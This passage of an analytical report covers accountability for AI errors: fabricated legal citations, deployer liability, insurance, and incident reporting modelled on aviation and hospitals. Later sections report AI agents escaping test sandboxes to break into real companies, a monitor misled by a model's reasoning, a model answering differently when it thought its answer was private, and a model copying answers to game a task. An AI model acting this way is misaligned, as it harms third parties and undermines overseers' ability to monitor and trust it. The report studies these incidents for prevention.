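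Better detection might explain part of the rise. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that the database grew from 149 cases to 690 in about six months. It objects that better detection should also have turned up many older cases, but this objection is not very strong because judges and opposing lawyers check the filings in front of them and have little reason to reread old ones.

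Detection also comes late, so a lawyer can file several bad briefs before a court reacts to the first. That may be how one family-court lawyer was called out in four cases within 30 days. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* found four other lawyers with two cases each among 114 American cases up to October 2025.

Some judges blame weak penalties. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), the judge wrote that there would not be "so many cases to cite" if fines and public embarrassment worked, according to the Daily Journal. But a count of people who broke a rule can't show how many others the penalty deterred.

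The fines do look small, however. In Vaquill's count, only 158 of the 587 entries involving lawyers had a dollar figure attached, and the median was $3,000. Suppose a lawyer files a brief with ten unchecked citations, each with GPT-5.1's 6.57% chance of being invented. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 49%. Suppose also that the court notices half of such briefs, and fines 27% of the lawyers it catches $3,000 each:

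0.49 × 0.5 × 0.27 × $3,000 ≈ $200

That may be less than the value of the time a lawyer would spend checking ten citations. But the example leaves out lost clients, damaged reputations, and the few very large penalties, the largest of which was about $110,000. Courts can also go beyond fines. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months, and in October a New York judge who had already ended a case over false citations ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). A lawyer who weighed all these consequences would check the citations.

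Many lawyers probably never made that calculation. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), lawyers in the first wave of cases repeatedly told courts that they did not know AI could make things up, or that they had treated it like an ordinary legal database. In the formula, they set *h* at zero. That excuse has become hard to believe, but a lawyer who knows that models invent cases may still not doubt a convincing citation on the screen.

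### Is the check really easy?

Anyone with a subscription to Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial databases, can easily confirm that a case exists. But Liu and colleagues note that commercial providers can charge up to $100 per search, and that CourtListener, the free American alternative, is incomplete. In their test, it had no match for 132 genuine citations. A Canadian tribunal could expect people to run "a simple search" because Canada has a free national database. People who represent themselves make up 59% of the American entries, and most of them have no subscription and no law licence that they could lose.

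Even the commercial databases briefly failed as a check. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the invented decisions to the sanctions order, and according to UNC Law Library, both Westlaw and Lexis copied in its full text, with working links. They removed the text within days.

In 933 of the 2,203 matters, or 42%, a filing cited a real decision for a point it does not support. To catch this kind of error, someone has to read the decision. Models can help, but not yet reliably. Liu and colleagues had AI agents with search tools look for errors planted in extracts from briefs. We can calculate from their published rates what each agent would do with a set of documents containing 100 bad passages.

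| Agent | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84 | 16 | about 122 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63 | 37 | about 20 |

Most agents detected over 80% of the citations to nonexistent cases, the error courts punish most readily. Wrong page numbers were the hardest to detect, partly because free databases often lack page numbers.

Cheaper tools may also help. Demir tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text, on 5,314 questions about what a court had cited a case for. In 1,670 of them, none of the listed options was right. Six ordinary language models still picked an option 38% to 86% of the time, while the most cautious decision model did so 30% of the time. Accepting the best language model's answer only when a decision model agreed halved the wrong citations. A person still has to review the disagreements,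 so this method reduces the work of checking but does not eliminate it.

### Three lawyers and no check

*Johnson v. Dunn* shows that liability can fail even in a large firm with a clear policy. The law firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system, and two of its motions contained five false citations from ChatGPT. The *Sanctions Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama describes what each lawyer did.

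A junior lawyer drafted the motions and sent them to two partners. One partner added the citations from ChatGPT without looking them up, although firm policy required written approval to use it for legal research. That partner returned one of the motions at about 2.45 on a Sunday morning. The junior lawyer, who did not normally check citations that a supervisor had added, checked the changes for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed both motions. The other partner, who led the practice group, never read the first motion and scanned the second within about fifteen minutes, skipping the citations because a colleague had already reviewed it.

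All three faced personal liability, and the one who signed told the court that a signature meant "verifying and accepting responsibility" for the contents. But each had reason to think someone else had checked. The second partner admitted to reading less closely than a sole reviewer would have, so adding a reviewer can reduce care.

The opposing side found the false citations eight days after the first motion. It had an interest in finding faults and did not assume that Butler Snow had checked. So the error was caught through comparison rather than through the threat of a penalty. The judge publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, but did not sanction the firm. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* questions whether such severe public penalties are the right solution.

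Butler Snow could have gone further than its policy by using a filing system that rejected any document until someone had attached a copy of each cited decision. This would have stopped the three invented cases and made someone look up the citations that were wrong. Florida's Supreme Court took a weaker step in May 2026, when it changed its rules to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and are accurately cited. Someone can meet that requirement by signing without opening a database, as happened in Alabama.

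Courts do seem to have found one useful incentive, which is to penalize lawyers less if they promptly admit an error. In a February 2026 case, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Leniency doesn't prevent the error, but it gives lawyers a reason to correct it before a judge relies on it.

### When the deployer pays

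In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, for its chatbot's mistake. A customer whose grandmother had died asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and another page on its website said so. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal disagreed, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and customers had no reason to trust one page more than another.

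This put the cost on the airline, as the table suggests it should. The customer could not easily have known which page was wrong, while the airline could have tested the chatbot against its own policy. But C$812 is a small sum for an airline, and most customers would not bring a case over it. For small errors that affect many people, *q* × *L* may stay too low for a deployer to pay for checks, unless customers can sue as a group or a regulator steps in.

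Insurance could give deployers a stronger reason to check, because an insurer sees losses across many companies. But some insurers are withdrawing cover. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI losses from general liability cover. A company without cover has more to lose from an error, but it also has no insurer that might tell it which checks to make.

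Other insurers have started to sell cover for AI errors. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that pay out if a model performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. That gives the insurer a reason to test the model before setting a price, much as a fire insurer inspects a building. But the policy wouldn't pay out for a model that was overconfident from the start and stayed that way, because its performance wouldn't have worsened. There is no good evidence yet that either kind of policy reduces errors.

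### California's suit against OpenAI

Only the developer can change the model itself. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* argues that invented output is a foreseeable engineering risk rather than a random glitch, which would make it harder for anyone involved to claim they couldn't have expected it. The paper bases this on a physics-style analysis of how models work, but the court record since 2023 seems enough to show that the risk is foreseeable. Developers of legal tools may be especially exposed to liability, since some marketed their products as free of hallucinations, yet those products gave false information on 17% to 33% of questions in one evaluation.

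The most prominent claim against a developer is still pending. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident.

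The case is about agents that acted without permission, not about confident wrong answers, so even if California wins, the ruling might not help someone a chatbot misinformed. The remedies are more relevant, because a court order can require a specific precaution, whereas damages leave a company free to decide that paying is cheaper. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. At least eight other states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, and their complaints include dangerous medical advice, which is closer to the problem of overconfidence.

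### A named person with a tested stop

Court cases take years, but an organisation can decide in advance who will answer for a model's output. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person responsible for every consequential decision. Under their proposal, before anyone acts, the organisation records who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. It adds the outcome later. The named person must have the power to stop the decision. Because they regard an untested power as only a claim, the organisation must also have used or tested it, or openly state that it has not.

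They also propose a register for AI agents, which can keep running after the person who started them has moved on. Each agent would have a named owner, who would state its purpose in one line. It would have only the access it needed for that purpose, and it would shut down on a set date unless someone extended it. This would at least ensure that somebody is watching each agent. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, but they warn that the survey is rough because a vendor of control tools paid for it.

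Putting a person's name on a record can also be unfair to them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers even when the operator had little control. A clerk who has to approve 200 model outputs in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each. If one is wrong, the organisation can point to the clerk's signature, even though that signature was never a real check. Automation bias makes this worse, because the clerk sees the model's answer first.

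Rosenbacke and colleagues do not cite Elish, but part of their proposal answers the objection. After a serious failure, they would judge the decision and the conditions in which people made it, not the outcome. Reviewers would check whether people had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered any warning in writing. People could then use the record to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that judging surgeons by outcomes leads some to refuse the sickest patients to keep their death rates low, which is defensive practice again. Research on accountability also supports judging how people reached a decision.

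In the clerk's case, such a review should lead to whoever set the workload. Courts sometimes reason similarly. In November 2026 a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over invented citations but fined only two, after the third said the filing had reached him at the last minute (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that this only narrows the problem. People who face too much personal liability will choose whatever is easiest to defend, but naming someone has no real effect if they face too little. Some failures also don't result from any single decision. And people can fill in a record of the process without doing the work, as seems to have happened with the surgical checklist in some hospitals.

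The tested stop is the best protection against that, and a deployer can apply it to ordinary work. A law firm could occasionally insert an invented citation into a draft before it reaches the lawyer who signs, with a safeguard that removes it before filing. If the lawyer catches 30 out of 30, they probably miss fewer than 10% of errors like these, although real errors may be harder to spot. If they miss many, the firm should first find out whether they had the time and database access to check, because punishing them would not fix a lack of either.

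## Do incident reports and post-mortems work on models?

After a failure, courts decide who is liable, while accident investigators look for the cause to prevent another failure. These aims can conflict, because people who fear a penalty tend to keep quiet. Aviation and medicine therefore protect people who report their own mistakes.

### How pilots and hospitals report mistakes

In October 1974, an incident on a United Airlines flight foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December. United shared the warning only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting programme in 1975 but received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The FAA can fine pilots or suspend their certificates, and the airline pilots' union insisted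 that someone else receive the reports, a job NASA took on in 1976.

Someone who unintentionally breaks an aviation rule now has ten days to send NASA a report. If they do, the FAA may still find a violation, but it won't fine or suspend them. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or people with another violation in the previous five years. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They may phone the reporter for details, then remove everything that identifies the person and destroy the original. If they see a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it. NASA shares the lessons through a public database and a monthly newsletter.

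By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed stretch of pavement for a taxiway. Nobody can count the accidents such changes prevented. The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety, according to the reference page *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. Reports fell 39% from 2019 to 2020, for example, when the pandemic grounded many flights.

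Hospitals hold morbidity and mortality conferences, where a doctor presents a case that went badly and colleagues work out why. Most American states keep such reviews out of malpractice trials so that doctors can speak openly. There is little evidence that the conferences prevent harm. Staff can also file incident reports, but in 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that these covered about 14% of the harm to Medicare patients in hospital. In most of the unreported cases, staff had not considered the event reportable.

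### Who reports a model's errors?

A model has no professional licence to lose, and its deployer can save everything it reads and writes, but someone still has to recognise that a record shows a problem. OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised network traffic from its agents in May 2026, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the engineers did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Automated monitoring doesn't solve this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

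Developers and deployers, unlike the model, can be sued or lose customers, so they have a reason to keep quiet about incidents. The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported within deadlines of 2 to 15 days, but it covers only harm that has already happened. It doesn't require anyone to report a wrong dose that a nurse catches in time. Pilots report many near misses like this, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them for AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a partial equivalent, a collection that includes incidents companies reported to it privately.

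### Anthropic's search of its old records

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. Two days later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. In these tests, a model must find information hidden on a practice network. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left the connection open.

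Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had identified all three by 24 July and published them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the incidents might have stayed hidden much longer.

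But in August, while collecting records for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic noticed a set of transcripts that the search had left out. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported in September that the wider search had found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

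Four known cases are too few to show that a search is reliable. A search that catches half of all such incidents has a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of finding all four. The reviewing model can also be misled by what it reads. When Anthropic tried one of its usual monitors on the most serious incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The records may also be false. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined in the OpenAI case were spoofed.

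A search for confident wrong answers would be harder still, because a false date looks just like a true one, while internet access leaves traces, such as web addresses, that a program can look for. A law firm that discovers one invented citation can have a program extract and look up every citation in its old documents, but it can't find every misread contract this way.

### Finding the cause

Investigators can ask a pilot what they saw and why they acted as they did. Investigators can put the same questions to a model, but its explanation may be made up. In July, Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, largely because the models' reasoning described the real systems as part of the exercise. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

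In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted the evidence as coming from real systems in about 1% of its actions. This fits the earlier finding that a model can judge its work better in a new session.

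The model's answers also depended on who it was told would see them. When Anthropic paused the record and asked about real-world harm, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when told the answer was private. Anthropic does not consider this a large effect, but it is another reason not to assume a model's account is candid.

Investigators can replay a case with one thing changed when the subject is a model, but not when it is a person. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but carried on. Anthropic replayed the record from key moments and added different pieces of information.

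| Added to the record | Replays in which the model still engaged with the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a difference, but more evidence that the company was real did not. This matches the model's answers, 75% of which included a claim that it was authorised. When Anthropic then asked who had given that permission, every reply included an admission that it had none.

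The evidence supported Mythos 5's account less well. Just before it committed to its plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Only an unmistakable statement that the system was real stopped it from following its original route. Reminding the model which systems were in scope made it stop in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A rule at the top of the prompt might therefore not have been enough for this model.

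The cause of a failure matters because different causes call for different remedies. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* lists ten cases in which a model's alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, a model had to write a general prompt for solving mathematics problems, but often copied the answers to the practice questions into it. The model stopped when the software made it note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The investigators took this as a sign that the copying came from poor judgement rather than deliberate cheating.

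The same method works on an ordinary wrong answer. Suppose a council's model gives a resident the wrong deadline for an appeal, and its context included an outdated web page. Staff could run the case 20 times with the page and 20 times without it. If the model is wrong 16 times with the page and once without it, they should remove the page. If it is wrong about equally often either way, they need to look for another cause.

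When an incident is replayed, an edited record may look unnatural to the model. A replay that starts halfway through also includes the model's earlier mistakes, which may influence what it does next. Outside services may have changed since the incident. Small choices in the set-up can affect replay results, so Anthropic is less certain about them than about its reading of the models' reasoning. A deployer also needs access to the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn.

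### Getting the lesson to every copy

A pilot who reads about a mistake in a newsletter may remember it on the next flight, but a model's weights don't change when a session ends. Even within a session, chatbots often fail to lower their confidence after doing badly. Some products save notes between sessions, but a note helps only if the software gives it to the model when a similar case comes up. To prevent a repeat, a person usually has to change the instructions, tools or checks, or the developer has to retrain the model.

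A change made after an incident can reach every copy of a model at once, whereas a safety newsletter may not reach every pilot, but it can also introduce a new fault in every copy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, partly to make better use of users' feedback, and the model became excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that OpenAI itself found the cause hard to identify, because changes that each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. Deployers therefore have to retest for more than the error that prompted an update.

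Suspected side effects can also lead a developer to drop a useful correction. Anthropic built impossible training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left them out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake that probably made the model's behaviour worse.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of simulated versions of the exercise, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The lower rates can't be credited to the post-mortem, because Anthropic had not been closely tracking the biased reasoning behind the incident until it investigated. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour and monitors that stop a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. These measures are sensible, but it is too early to say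 how many incidents they prevent.

### AI in hospital safety reporting

Some hospitals are using their existing safety reporting systems to collect reports of AI problems. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is introducing a flag that lets staff mark a safety report as involving AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). Clinicians who understand AI help review some of these reports, and a separate inbox takes problems that do not affect safety. MedStar Health, another American hospital group, also lets staff report AI problems through its safety system.

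Raj Ratwani, who directs MedStar's centre for human factors, calls this "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else for an error that AI caused, or may not know that AI was involved. Staff also miss many errors. In simulations Ratwani described, 75% of physicians failed to catch an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient. Omissions are probably even harder to notice, because a note that leaves out an allergy can still read well.

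A single hospital may also see too few errors to recognise a pattern. Suppose 50 hospitals each use the same tool to write 1,000 notes a week, and the tool leaves out an allergy in one note in 2,000. Each hospital gets one such note every two weeks on average. If staff notice a quarter of them, the average hospital will take eight weeks to notice its first, and may dismiss it as a one-off. By then the tool will have made about 200 of these errors across the 50 hospitals. If the hospitals pooled their reports, they would have about six in the first week.

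Pooling requires a shared way of counting. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many. Recording both numbers makes sense, because a single fault may need one repair but leave 200 patients' notes to correct. Hospitals could also have their software attach a list of the AI tools used in a patient's care to every safety report, so that connecting an incident to a tool does not depend on a busy nurse suspecting the tool.

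### What an incident report should contain

In the Birmingham case, a saved record of the Copilot session could have shown immediately where the false West Ham match came from. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs of an agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about its tools. The record of a confident wrong answer should contain at least six items.

| Item | What to save | What it could have shown in Birmingham |
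|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact model and the date | Whether the same version repeats the error |
| Prompt | The user's question and any standing instructions | Whether the question assumed that a match had taken place |
| Context | Earlier messages and any documents supplied | Whether something in them had suggested West Ham |
| Tools | Every search or other action, and its result | Whether a web page contained the false match or Copilot made it up |
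| Output | The full answer, including any stated confidence | Whether the police left out a warning |
| Who relied on it | Everyone who used the answer or passed it on | Which people and documents needed a correction |

These records may contain private information. Removing names, as NASA does, protects people but can make an exact replay impossible. The deployer should keep the original under restricted access for investigators and share a version without names. It should also save the same six items for near misses, where someone catches the error in time, because they can reveal the same fault before it does harm.
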